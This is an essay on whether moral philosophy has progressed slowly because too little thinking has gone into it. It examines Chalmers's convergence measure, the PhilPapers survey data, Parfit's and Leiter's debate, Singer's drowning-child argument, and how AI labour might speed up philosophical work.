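# Whether Slow Progress in Moral Philosophy Reflects a Shortage of Cognitive Labour

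## What slow progress in ethics means and how it is measured

Moral philosophy, also called ethics, is the study of how people ought to live and act. It has three main parts. Normative ethics is the study of which acts, rules or traits are right or good, and why. One question is whether it is ever right to break a promise in order to do more good. Applied ethics is the study of particular practical questions, such as whether it is permissible to eat animals. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. A typical metaethical question is whether slavery would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. Moral realists say yes, because they hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realists deny that there are such truths.

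People have argued about ethical questions for more than two thousand years, and philosophers still agree on few of the fundamental ones. One explanation, the labour diagnosis, is that ethics has advanced slowly mainly because too little competent thinking has gone into it. Cognitive labour here means thinking work on a question, measured by how many thinkers work on it, for how long and how well. If the labour diagnosis is right, a large supply of reasoning from AI systems could speed ethics up a great deal, but if something else holds the subject back, the same supply might produce many papers and few answers.

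Progress in moral philosophy is a change in what inquirers know, understand or agree on. It differs from moral improvement in society, which is a change in how people treat one another, and either can happen without the other. A country can abolish a cruel punishment because it costs too much while its philosophers go on disputing punishment, and philosophers could settle a question that no legislature acts on.

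### Three questions about progress

David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), asks whether there is progress in philosophy, whether there is as much as in science, and, if there is less, why there isn't more. He thinks the answer to the first question is obviously yes and concentrates on the other two. His thesis is that philosophers as a body have not converged to any large extent on true answers to the big questions, such as how mind relates to body, whether there is a god, and what the fundamental principles of morality are.

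In the thesis, "convergence" means a rise over time in the share of informed people who accept the same answer to a question. Chalmers measures it from the start of a period to the end, using whichever answer is dominant at the end. The questions that count are the ones the field regarded as big at the start. A list drawn up today would leave out questions that earlier generations had settled, since people keep calling a question big partly because they still disagree about it. "Large" means as much convergence as mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology saw over the same period. The thesis specifies convergence "to the truth" because a field that came to agree on a falsehood would have gone backwards.

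He left the exact measure of agreement open, but suggested a variant of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement between pairs of respondents and Dₑ is the rate expected by chance. If a question has two answers and chance means a coin toss, two people would disagree half the time, so Dₑ is 0.5. If 80 percent of a field gives one answer and 20 percent the other, two members picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and α is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. A split of 95 to 5 scores 0.81. A field therefore needs near-unanimity to score high, and even a comfortable majority scores low. Chalmers also raised the possibility of squaring the result, which would reduce 0.36 to 0.13.

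Nobody has the data to apply this measure properly. That would take surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909, and matching surveys of mathematicians and physicists. Chalmers instead compared the 23 open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By the count in the 2014 paper, mathematicians had solved about ten of Hilbert's problems to everyone's satisfaction and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and had come close on almost none. The gap is probably wider now, because AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

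The comparison is a little unfair to philosophy. Hilbert chose problems precise enough for a proof to resolve, whereas Russell was writing an introduction for general readers and chose questions that had already been open for centuries. A mathematical question such as what numbers are would be a closer match to Russell's, and nobody has settled that either. Russell's book is also mostly about knowledge and what exists, with little about ethics, so it bears on moral philosophy only by analogy.

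Chalmers acknowledged that some moral and political questions are no longer treated as open because nearly everyone now agrees about them. His example is whether all people are equal, and he remarked in passing that agreement among philosophers on this point reflects agreement in society more generally. If philosophers changed their views along with everyone else in one of the clearest cases of convergence in ethics, extra thinking by philosophers may not have produced that agreement. This makes it harder to attribute slow progress to a shortage of cognitive labour.

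### What philosophers believe

The best evidence on current opinion comes from two surveys run through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In 2009 the organisers sent 30 questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, and roughly 47 percent replied. The follow-up, Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, had 100 questions and went to a much wider group of philosophers who publish in English, 1,785 of whom completed it.

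Both surveys had a question on moral realism and one on the three main families of normative theory. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its results are. Deontologists hold that people must keep certain duties, such as the duty not to kill the innocent, even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from character and what an honest or generous person would do. The figures below give the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

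| Question and answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics: moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Metaethics: moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Metaethics: other | 16% | 12% |
| Normative ethics: deontology | 26% | 32% |
| Normative ethics: consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| Normative ethics: virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |
| Normative ethics: other | 32% | 18% |
| Is there philosophical progress? None | not asked | 4% |
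| Is there philosophical progress? A little | not asked | 47% |
| Is there philosophical progress? A lot | not asked | 42% |
| Is there philosophical progress? Other | not asked | 8% |

Bourget and Chalmers warn against reading the two columns as a trend. The 2020 survey covered a much broader group. Its form also made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which is why the shares for normative ethics add up to more than 100 percent. The 2009 percentages include people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, while the 2020 percentages leave them out. In comparable departments, counted the same way, support for virtue ethics was 18.2 percent in both years, although the columns seem to show it doubling.

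A single survey can't show convergence, which is a change in agreement over time, but low agreement today limits how much convergence can have occurred. In 2020, 25 percent of respondents endorsed only virtue ethics, 21 percent only consequentialism and 20 percent only deontology. A theory that a quarter of philosophers now hold can have gained at most 25 percentage points of support, whether since Kant's time or Aristotle's. Agreement on moral realism is higher, but in 2009 realists outnumbered anti-realists by only two to one among those who took a side, which gives 0.11 on the formula above.

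Respondents agreed far more on some practical questions. In 2020, 82 percent of those who answered thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 percent thought capital punishment impermissible. Slow progress is therefore clearest in ethical theory. A survey like this cannot show whether philosophers reached these practical views through argument or share them with most other academics for other reasons.

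Nearly nine in ten respondents saw at least a little progress in philosophy. That answers only the first of the three questions, since respondents weren't asked to compare philosophy with science. The sample also has limits. Only 23 percent of the people invited in 2020 completed the survey, and about 80 percent of those described themselves as analytic philosophers (the tradition dominant in English-speaking departments). They came from every branch of philosophy, so the results don't show what ethics specialists in particular think.

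### Other measures of progress

Agreement on true answers is one of several measures of progress. *Thinking About Progress* (Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, 2022) describes four, drawn from the older debate about scientific progress. A field might advance by getting closer to the truth (even if it never reaches it), by solving problems, by gaining knowledge, or by gaining understanding.

Understanding has the most defenders as a standard of philosophical progress. Arnon Keren (2023), in *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy*, argues that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems, and that widespread disagreement would then not show that progress has been small. Dellsén, Firing and Lawler (2024), in *What is philosophical progress?*, offer an account on which arguments, counterexamples and distinctions can all contribute to progress. Chalmers accepts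 that philosophers now understand the big questions far better than they did, and counts this as real progress, but thinks that settling for it means aiming lower. He suspected that most philosophers mainly want to find out what is true. The later survey only partly supports this. Asked for the most important aim of philosophy, with more than one answer allowed, 56 percent of respondents chose understanding and 42 percent chose truth or knowledge.

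Whether a shortage of cognitive labour explains slow progress in ethics depends heavily on how progress is measured. If the measure is understanding, ethics has not been especially slow, since more thinking almost inevitably brings more distinctions and objections, and there is little to explain. Ethics looks stuck when the measure is convergence, which is also what matters most to people waiting for answers. A hospital committee deciding who gets a transplant, for example, needs a verdict as well as a good understanding of the considerations.

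Moral philosophy can also progress by ruling views out. The simplest version of utilitarianism tells people to do whatever produces the most well-being. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Simple utilitarianism seems to require the killing, and most people take this as a reason to reject it. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all of them regard as establishing their conclusions, this objection was one of the candidates. Other forms of utilitarianism survived it. Two-level utilitarians, for example, say that people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life, because doing so has the best results overall, and calculate consequences only in special cases. Usually, more careful versions of a theory replace the crude ones and the major rival theories survive, because opponents of an argument can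 generally reject one of its premises without giving up much.

Philosophers also seem to have settled some smaller questions. The standard example is the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Edmund Gettier supported it with cases in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Chalmers cites this as a point of large convergence, but in the 2020 survey, 24 percent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the justified-true-belief analysis.

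Lewis Ross (2026), in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, suggests looking for progress in the small research communities within philosophy. He observes that the discipline now resembles a mature science in its specialisation and its thousands of narrow publications, yet most of these seem to add to disagreement, and philosophers are reluctant to take each other's findings on trust. He thinks there may be a sense in which many big questions already have answers. Applied to ethics, his suggestion would mean that a community of consequentialists could be making steady progress on its own terms while the profession stays divided. But a community of deontologists could be just as productive. Where their answers contradict each other, at least one community is wrong, and outsiders have no agreed way to tell which.

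### The case against aiming at agreement

Some philosophers doubt that agreement would be worth much if it came. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, holds that agreement is valuable only when it is a sign of truth, and asks when it would be. The classic answer is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each member of a group judges a yes-or-no question independently and has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 40 percent of the time, it is about 2 percent.

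Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough, since they rarely adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it. She worries that they are not accurate enough. Psychologists have found that people gather and weigh evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, a tendency called myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not, and each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. More intelligent people seem just as prone to this bias. So a philosopher's chance of ending up with the right answer depends heavily on having started with it, and nobody knows how often that happens. Scientists have the same bias, but they agree more on what counts as evidence, and experiments can gradually weaken support for a mistaken view.

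This applies especially to ethics, because Smith expects the bias to be strongest on concrete questions where people arrive with firm convictions, such as how to live well or what governments may do, and weaker on abstract ones like the rules of modal logic. However, her argument weakens convergence as evidence of truth less than it weakens agreement. If many philosophers gave up a view they had been attached to and moved to the same alternative, myside bias could not explain the change, because it favours keeping the old view. Such a change would be some evidence of truth even if a standing majority is not. Smith notes that such conversions happen, but rarely.

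Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two philosophical communities, both as large and long-lived as one likes. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the core questions, including how we should live, and they argue only over details. In the other, no answer stays popular for long. Helton finds it obvious that something has gone wrong in the first community, even if nobody there is under pressure to conform. For readers who do not share this reaction, she starts instead from the claim that it is very hard to imagine such a community reaching lasting agreement through good arguments of the kind philosophers now use. She concludes that either convergence of this sort is a symptom of some defect, or present methods are so crude that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge.

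Both options count against the hope that more labour will bring ethics to agreed answers. But the argument relies heavily on what people can imagine, and failing to imagine a route to agreement is weak evidence that none exists. The thesis is also hard to extend to all of ethics, because philosophers have converged on the equality of persons and few would call that a defect in the profession. Helton limits the claim to at least some areas of philosophy, without saying which.

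### Five explanations and what each predicts

Chalmers lists seven possible explanations for the lack of convergence and thinks all of them may be partly right. His list does not include a simple shortage of thinking. Adding that to the explanations on his list that matter most for ethics gives five to test. They differ in what we should expect to happen if careful thinking becomes plentiful.

- Too little thinking. Convergence should rise as the hours go in, without any change of method, and it should rise soonest on questions that few people have worked on.
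- No method that compels agreement. Plentiful thinking should produce more arguments and better-defended versions of every rival theory, while the shares of philosophers behind each theory hardly move. The exceptions would be points that a proof or a plain fact can settle.
- The limits of human minds. More thinkers of ordinary human ability should make little difference. Abler ones might agree among themselves, possibly for reasons people could not follow. Chalmers raises the possibility that humans could build artificial minds that go on to build still better ones, until some of them can answer the big questions.
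- No single truth to find. Thinkers who start from different values should stay apart however long they reason. Where they do agree, the agreement should track a shared upbringing or, for AI systems, shared training.
- Slow uptake, meaning the process by which people read, understand, accept and act on a moral idea. Good answers might come quickly, or exist already, and the number of people who accept them would still grow at about the old pace.

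Some explanations for slow progress in ethics are hard to tell apart. We would expect lasting disagreement if ethics lacks a method, but also if it lacks a single truth, and we could see the difference only if somebody found a better method and tried it. The labour explanation is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that there has not been enough thinking yet. To be testable, it has to include some estimate of how much would be enough.

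## The view that too little thinking has been done

The best-known argument that too little thinking has gone into moral philosophy comes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (the blog post *Parfit on the Birth of Ethics*, 2006, reproduces the passage). Parfit was answering people who think ethics cannot progress because philosophers have already said everything. He thought very few people had ever made non-religious ethics their life's work. The Buddha and Confucius might count, along with a few ancient Greeks and Romans. A few more followed more than a thousand years later, including David Hume in the eighteenth century and Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth. After Sidgwick, several atheists became professional moral philosophers, but most worked on metaethics rather than on which acts are right. Parfit thought many people began studying non-religious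 ethics systematically only in the 1960s.

He also held that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that open disbelief by a majority was very recent. Since nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree on ethics as they do on mathematics, he concluded only that it was "not irrational to have high hopes". If serious work began in the 1960s, the record of disagreement is short, and it gives little support to the inferences philosophers often draw from it, that ethics has no reliable methods or no truths to find.

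Michael Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, disputes Parfit's account of religion. In the main tradition of Western Christianity, Rosen argues, God commands what people can recognise as good by their own reason, which is why Catholic thinkers felt free to take so much from Aristotle. He adds that secular people also disagree about life and death, justice and equality. If he is right, centuries of work by theologians count as cognitive labour on ethics, and Parfit's total is much too low. Parfit's defenders can answer that a medieval theologian could ask why suicide is wrong but could not conclude that it is permissible. Work under that restriction is weak evidence of what free enquiry could achieve.

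### How old secular ethics is

In his 2009 blog post *Is "Secular Moral Theory" Really Relatively Young?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter doubted the argument from youth. He pointed out that an introductory ethics course may well begin with Aristotle, while no physics course begins with Aristotle's physics. He added that even if we skip the Middle Ages, secular ethics has a continuous history of about 250 years, compared with about 150 for secular biology. Leiter doubted that ethics could claim as much progress as biology.

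Many of the 42 replies were about what "secular" means. Bill Edmundson proposed calling a theory secular if God plays no part in its details. By that test, most natural science has been secular since around 1800, but English-language moral philosophy became secular only in the late nineteenth century, as Sidgwick's influence displaced that of the clergyman William Paley. Edmundson thought ethics could not become secular before biology did, because ethics is about human beings, and until Darwin nobody could explain where they came from without a creator. Robert Hockett preferred a much earlier date, because the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had said in the seventeenth century that his moral theory would hold even if there were no God. Others went back to Epicurus, who believed in gods but gave them no role in ethics.

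Alastair Norcross thought truly secular ethics had hardly begun. Philosophers test theories against their intuitions about particular cases, and he argued that centuries of religious teaching have shaped many of those intuitions, even in atheists. That would explain why no simple theory fits them all. His claim also makes the argument from youth very hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any remaining disagreement on religious influence. And if bad intuitions are the obstacle, more thinking will help only when it exposes them. Norcross believed philosophers had started to expose them, partly through brain-imaging experiments on moral judgement.

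The choice of date may matter less than either side assumed. Another commenter noted that Newton's side used theological premises when arguing with Leibniz about the nature of space. Physics made enormous progress while many physicists still gave God a role in their theories, so a field doesn't have to be free of religion to make progress.

Avi Craimer gave a better reason for dating the subject from about 1970. He thought Parfit's optimism rested on a new way of doing ethics, associated with John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Earlier philosophers had often appealed to principles they found self-evident, while the newer ones relied more on judgements about concrete situations. They treated these judgements a little like data, and adjusted principles and judgements until they fitted together. They also accepted more complicated theories, with several interacting principles,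 and stopped waiting for metaethics to settle what morality is. Craimer thought this approach had already produced results in law, medical ethics and political philosophy.

His account makes the short record easier to believe. But if ethics began to progress quickly in the 1970s because philosophers changed how they worked, then earlier centuries lacked a good method as well as enough thinkers, and additional labour alone would not have solved the problem.

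Even if ethics is a young field, its youth is a poor explanation for its slow progress. One commenter mentioned condensed matter physics and genome sequencing, young fields that advanced quickly, but these had the advantage of inheriting instruments, techniques and settled results from older sciences. Darwinian biology is a closer comparison. The period of ethics that began in the mid-1960s is now about as old as Darwin's theory was in 1919, and by then biologists had accepted common descent and begun mapping genes on chromosomes. Ethicists have not agreed on any result of similar importance.

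Two of the replies suggested measuring professional person-hours instead of years, and one of these commenters thought physical science had received far more of them, partly because of war research. This measure is close to what "cognitive labour" means here, and it weakens Leiter's comparison considerably, because the long history he described may contain rather little work. If five people in each of eighty generations had worked full time on secular ethics, two thousand years would have produced 400 careers. A single generation of 1,000 professionals would provide more than twice as many.

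Leiter made a stronger argument in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010). He wrote that moral philosophers have worked as a professional class in universities for well over a century, and that many of their predecessors were rich enough to think about whatever they liked. Followers of Kant and utilitarians have been refining their theories for more than two hundred years. He doubted that ignorance, irrationality or bias explains why such people still disagree about every foundational principle. Parfit's supporters can reply that many of the professionals spent the early and middle twentieth century on metaethics, but this accounts for only part of the period, and the profession has grown a great deal since.

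Leiter's best evidence is that two centuries of labour have improved the rival moral theories without bringing their supporters together. Most utilitarians think John Stuart Mill improved on Jeremy Bentham. In a related working paper, Leiter contrasts this progress within a tradition with science, where each new theory appears closer to the truth than the one it replaced, so scientists can expect their successors to do better still. Kantians do not think later utilitarians have come closer to the truth than earlier ones, and utilitarians say the same of later Kantians. We would expect this pattern if ethics lacks a method that compels agreement. A shortage of labour would explain it only if something changes once there is enough labour.

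Ralph Wedgwood, replying to the National Humanities Center essay, thought Leiter had exaggerated the disagreement. All moral philosophers agree that people should normally keep promises, help those in need and refrain from torture, and Wedgwood said that almost the only concrete cases dividing their theories involve runaway trolleys. He overstated the agreement, since philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey also disagreed about capital punishment. More usefully, he pointed out that a philosopher may defend a theory while giving it only a 40 percent chance of being true, because the two main rivals get 30 percent each. Debate can therefore look more deadlocked than philosophers' opinions are. But people with such weak preferences should change sides fairly often as new arguments appear, and philosophers rarely do.

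### The unfilled map of positions

In November 2025, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works full time on AI safety, offered a more specific version of the view that too little thinking has been done. He did so in a comment on Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a post about training AI systems by rewarding good results. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, had complained in the comments that Ord, a trained philosopher, was doing this work while philosophical problems about AI went unsolved.

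Thornley thinks of a philosophical question as a large map of all the possible answers, the most serious objections to each one, the replies to those objections, and so on. He gave three reasons why people have filled in so little of it. A philosopher can spend a lifetime on one small part. People make mistakes, so later philosophers can't rely even on that part. And checking philosophy is not much quicker than producing it, so the mistakes are slow to find. He expects AI assistants to be very good at filling in the map, and thinks this would greatly speed up progress.

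The work could quickly become more than a profession can do. Suppose a debate contains 1,000 distinct claims, and we want to know how each bears on every other. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. At an hour per pair and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 250 years. The claims in most pairs would turn out to be irrelevant to each other, but a philosopher can't know which pairs those are without looking at them.

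Errors also compound. If an argument builds on 20 earlier results, each with a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A careful philosopher would rather start again than rely on such an argument. If checking raised the figure for each result to 99.9 percent, the chance that all 20 are sound would rise to about 98 percent. Work could then accumulate without anyone having to think of anything new.

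Thornley had earlier written that a newcomer to one of these questions must read and think hard about at least ten papers, and probably many more. Trying to resolve the question would probably take a whole book, which few people would read. Most philosophers end up with a best guess, and anything they are confident of is usually a small point, such as a fatal objection to one variant of a view. Thornley thought the labour required was only part of the trouble. Philosophers also start from different basic intuitions that argument can't shift, and on some questions there are proofs that every answer has an unattractive implication. His example was Parfit, who spent decades on a later book, *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics and metaethics, and persuaded very few of his colleagues.

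A similar idea came up in August 2026 in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, in response to Kaufman (2026). Daniel Kaufman argued that philosophy will never accumulate agreed truths and is closer to literature than to science, so it matters who does the thinking. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that philosophers do accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why. Much of their work is testing a view against one objection after another, or altering the view slightly to see which problems the new version avoids. The main limit on this work is the number of combinations to try, and Jimenez-Cordero expected AI to become better at it than people.

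This is the most plausible form of the labour diagnosis, because mapping the arguments takes up philosophers' time and more labour would clearly advance it. But finishing the map would not necessarily produce convergence. Utilitarians and Kantians would learn exactly which unwelcome conclusions they had to accept to keep their theories. Whether they then gave up those theories would depend on how much weight they gave those conclusions, which a map of arguments can't settle.

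### What AI labour would relieve

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (2023), Clay and Ontiveros compare the likely effect of AI on philosophy with that of writing, which freed philosophers from relying on memory and let them argue with people they would never meet. They describe tools that would recommend reading, summarise a literature, relate positions to one another, simulate an absent opponent, translate arguments into formal logic and work out their consequences. They expect the tools that relate positions to help most, because philosophers can hold only so much in mind at once.

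Their argument that this would bring progress has three steps. First, philosophers with such tools would be much better at finding alternatives to their views, spotting their own errors and constructing arguments. Second, people who are better at these tasks are more likely to arrive at true views, or at least to get further towards them. Third, a field progresses when its members do either. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Spotting errors leads towards the truth if errors are what keep people from it, but a philosopher with excellent tools and a mistaken starting point may only end up with a more consistent version of the mistake. The definition of progress is also broad, since getting further towards a true view counts even if nobody ever agrees on one.

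In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AI makes progress in philosophy, it should be quick, because philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people do it by reasoning rather than observation. A new drug has to go through human trials, however quickly somebody designs it. A philosopher comparing two theories of promising needs no laboratory, so once thinking is plentiful, little else should delay the work. Bentham's Bulldog does not present this as evidence that AI will be good at philosophy. The argument is sound for ethical theory but applies less well to applied ethics, where philosophers often need to know facts such as whether fish feel pain. Working without experiments also has a drawback, since scientists use them to discover their mistakes.

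These arguments involve three kinds of scarcity, and AI labour would not relieve them equally.

Parfit was mainly concerned that too few people had worked on moral philosophy. Even in a large profession, very few people may work on a particular question. Ord estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought nearly all the rest had never heard of the questions Wei Dai wanted answered, and would be unlikely to change their life's work if they had. AI would relieve this kind of shortage most directly, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a system and assign them to any question. But copies with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand independent thinkers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training different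 systems and trusting them most where they agree, which would help only if their training really differed.

Thornley's example of lifetimes spent on one small part of the field illustrates the shortage of time per question. AI would relieve much of this shortage as well, since a system can read a whole literature and follow an argument through many rounds of objection and reply. But a person who wants to judge the outcome must still read it, and Wei Dai warned that the tree of arguments might grow too large for anyone to read in time, in which case the shortage would be in reading arguments rather than writing them.

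Poor coordination and a lack of trust in earlier results are harder to fix. Clay and Ontiveros propose a shared database to which philosophers would submit sets of premises and rules of inference. Reviewers would reject those too far from sound, and the system would combine the rest, look for conflicts and draw new conclusions. It would also show users which arguments their colleagues found most convincing, and let them communicate with each other without the delays of journals and conferences. AI could do most of the cross-referencing, but Clay and Ontiveros expected people to go on checking whether one claim supports another. If checking takes as long as Thornley believes, the database would grow faster than people could check whether to trust it.

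Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about checking, arguing that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him. This is compatible with Thornley's claim, because judging that an argument is skilful is different from judging that its conclusion is true. Philosophers could use judgements of skill, which are easier to make, to select and train better AI reasoners. But to build on those systems' conclusions, they would need to know whether the conclusions were true, and AI checkers could help with that only if philosophers could tell when the checkers were right.

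## The view that philosophy lacks a method that settles questions

Mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and chemists can repeat one another's experiments. Many philosophers think their subject has no comparable way to check results, and that this is why centuries of argument have not led them to agree. If they are right, more thinking of the same kind will produce more arguments but settle very little.

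### Why arguments fail to compel agreement

Chalmers defends a version of this view in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* Mathematical proofs start from axioms and scientific arguments from observations. Nearly everyone in the field accepts these starting points and the steps that follow, so they have to accept the conclusion, however surprising. Chalmers calls a premise a consensus premise if the field regards it as undeniable or thinks denying it would have severe drawbacks. An argument is decisive if all its premises and inferences have that status. Both definitions depend on how people react, so a sound argument could fail to be decisive because too many people reject it.

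Philosophers can borrow consensus premises from science and mathematics, but these almost never lead to a philosophical conclusion on their own. Suppose biologists establish that fish feel pain. To conclude that people should stop eating fish, a philosopher also needs a claim about how much a fish's pain matters compared with people's interest in eating fish, and opponents can reject that claim without seeming unreasonable. Chalmers thinks almost every argument for a positive answer to a big question has a premise that opponents can reject this easily, a problem called premise deniability.

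A physicist can always save a theory from an awkward experimental result by changing a background assumption, such as that the instrument was working. But after a few such rescues, colleagues stop taking the theory seriously. Philosophers rarely dismiss a view for this reason. When they reject an argument's conclusion, they often work backwards to find a premise they can deny. They may learn something surprising about their own view, which survives in a more careful form. Chalmers calls the result sophisticated disagreement. It recurs at smaller scales because supporters of the more careful view divide over how to answer new objections.

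Combining many arguments for the same conclusion helps less than one might expect. Chalmers observes that people who can reject each argument without giving up much can usually reject all of them together in the same way. Greater ability doesn't seem to help much either, since the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as others do.

### The drowning child

A famous argument about charity shows how this works in ethics. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about refugees who were dying in East Bengal for lack of food, shelter and medical care. He asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin your clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that you ought to do it. The full argument goes roughly like this:

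1. It is bad when people suffer and die for lack of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so (the rescue principle).
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore, they ought to give that money.

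The conclusion is more demanding than it looks. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life, and someone who earns $60,000 a year could live on $20,000. The other $40,000 would save eight people a year. Under the rescue principle, this person must give all of it, except what they would spend on something that matters about as much as a life.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone denies that these deaths are bad. Opponents have several other options, each with its own drawbacks.

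| Opponent | What the opponent rejects | Cost of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who doubts that aid works | The claim that donations prevent suffering and death | Having to show that even the best-tested charities fail |
| Someone who thinks we owe more to people nearby | The rescue principle, for distant strangers | Having to explain why distance matters if you could save a faraway child by pressing a button |
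| Someone who thinks each person owes only a fair share | The rescue principle, when others could help but don't | If two adults find two drowning children and one adult walks away, the other may save one child and leave the second |
| Someone who thinks people may favour their own projects | The rescue principle, once a person has given a lot | After enough rescues, a person may walk past the next drowning child |
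| A libertarian who recognises only duties not to harm | Any general duty to help strangers | A passer-by who leaves the child in the pond violates no duty |

Singer's supporters also have to accept an unwelcome implication, that nearly everyone who buys an expensive holiday acts wrongly, probably including themselves. None of these implications is as hard to accept as the denial of an axiom of arithmetic, and people who feel strongly enough about the conclusion will accept them.

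Singer also offered a weaker principle, that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. This principle is harder to reject, but someone who thinks a career or a child's music lessons are morally significant can accept it and give much less than the stronger principle requires. Weakening the premise gains agreement by making the conclusion less demanding, which is the difficulty Chalmers describes.

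People can't determine by logic alone which claim to give up. Suppose two readers are each 95 percent confident that premises 1 and 3 are both true. One is 90 percent confident in the rescue principle, and so must be at least 85 percent confident in the conclusion (0.90 + 0.95 − 1). The other is only 10 percent confident in the conclusion, and so can be at most 15 percent confident in the rescue principle (0.10 + 1 − 0.95). Both readers are consistent, so neither can show that the other has reasoned incorrectly.

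A thousand more papers on Singer's argument could still achieve a lot. Economists could measure how many lives a donation saves, which might settle the dispute about whether aid works. Philosophers could invent cases that separate distance from other factors, such as whether the victim is visible, and some defenders of nearby duties might find that they had never cared about distance itself. Other papers could show that a version of the fair-share view contradicts itself. These papers would also help newcomers, as Chalmers thinks arguments can move people who have no firm opinion. In his own experience, his argument that the mind can extend into objects such as notebooks seems to have won over more people than his arguments that consciousness is not physical, where readers already had strong commitments.

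The papers probably could not settle how much of their lives people may keep for themselves. Some people have a bedrock intuition that morality can't require giving up nearly everything. They can't support it with anything more basic, and they won't abandon it for a theory. Others feel just as strongly that a distant child matters as much as the one in the pond. Psychologists might find that the first group's intuition comes from self-interest. But to discredit it, a philosopher would need the further premise that intuitions with that origin deserve no weight, and opponents could reject that too.

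Singer's argument has had half a century of attention. The *Study Guide* on utilitarianism.net describes his essay as one of the most influential in applied ethics, and Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits it with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. Philosophers still disagree about the rescue principle. We would expect this if the obstacle is a missing method, though it does not prove that they will always disagree.

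### Why philosophers might lack a method

Premise deniability describes the problem but does not explain its cause. Chalmers considers seven explanations. Four concern philosophy's methods and institutions, one is anti-realism, and two concern the limits of human minds.

The most popular explanation among philosophers is that questions leave philosophy once somebody finds a good way to answer them. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics grew out of philosophy this way. The remaining questions lack such a method, so philosophers disagree about them. Chalmers accepts part of this, but points out that the new fields often left the original questions unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind relates to the body. *Philosophy and the Understanding of Ignorance* adds that philosophers help reformulate questions along the way, so it is artificial to say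 that exactly the same question moves into science. Economists can measure how a tax affects incomes, for instance, but whether to give priority to the poorest remains a moral question.

A deeper problem is that this explains why the remaining questions are hard as a group, but not why any particular question remains. Hospitals discharge patients who recover, so the patients still on the wards are ill, but that doesn't explain why a particular patient hasn't recovered.

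Some disputes may persist because people use the same word differently. If one reader of Singer uses "ought" for whatever would be best and another uses it only for what people deserve blame for not doing, they may seem to disagree when they don't. Chalmers thinks this happens often, especially in debates about free will and language, and that clearing up these confusions brings progress. But a substantive disagreement often remains, since the two readers could agree on every definition and still disagree about whether to give the $40,000. Chalmers finds it quite implausible that differences in word use explain the disagreement over many fundamental questions about what people should do.

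Philosophical claims may also be too far from clear data. Chalmers replies that scientists have reached agreement about the distant past and about particles nobody can see, and that mathematics seems just as remote from observation. If axioms and intuitions serve as data in mathematics, we still need to know why philosophers lack equally useful data. The drowning child case suggests a partial answer. Nearly everyone would save the child, and this shared judgement is a datum, but the rescue principle and most of its rivals fit it equally well. These principles disagree mainly about cases on which people also disagree. More shared judgements would narrow the options, but philosophers can't create them by experiment the way physicists can collect new measurements.

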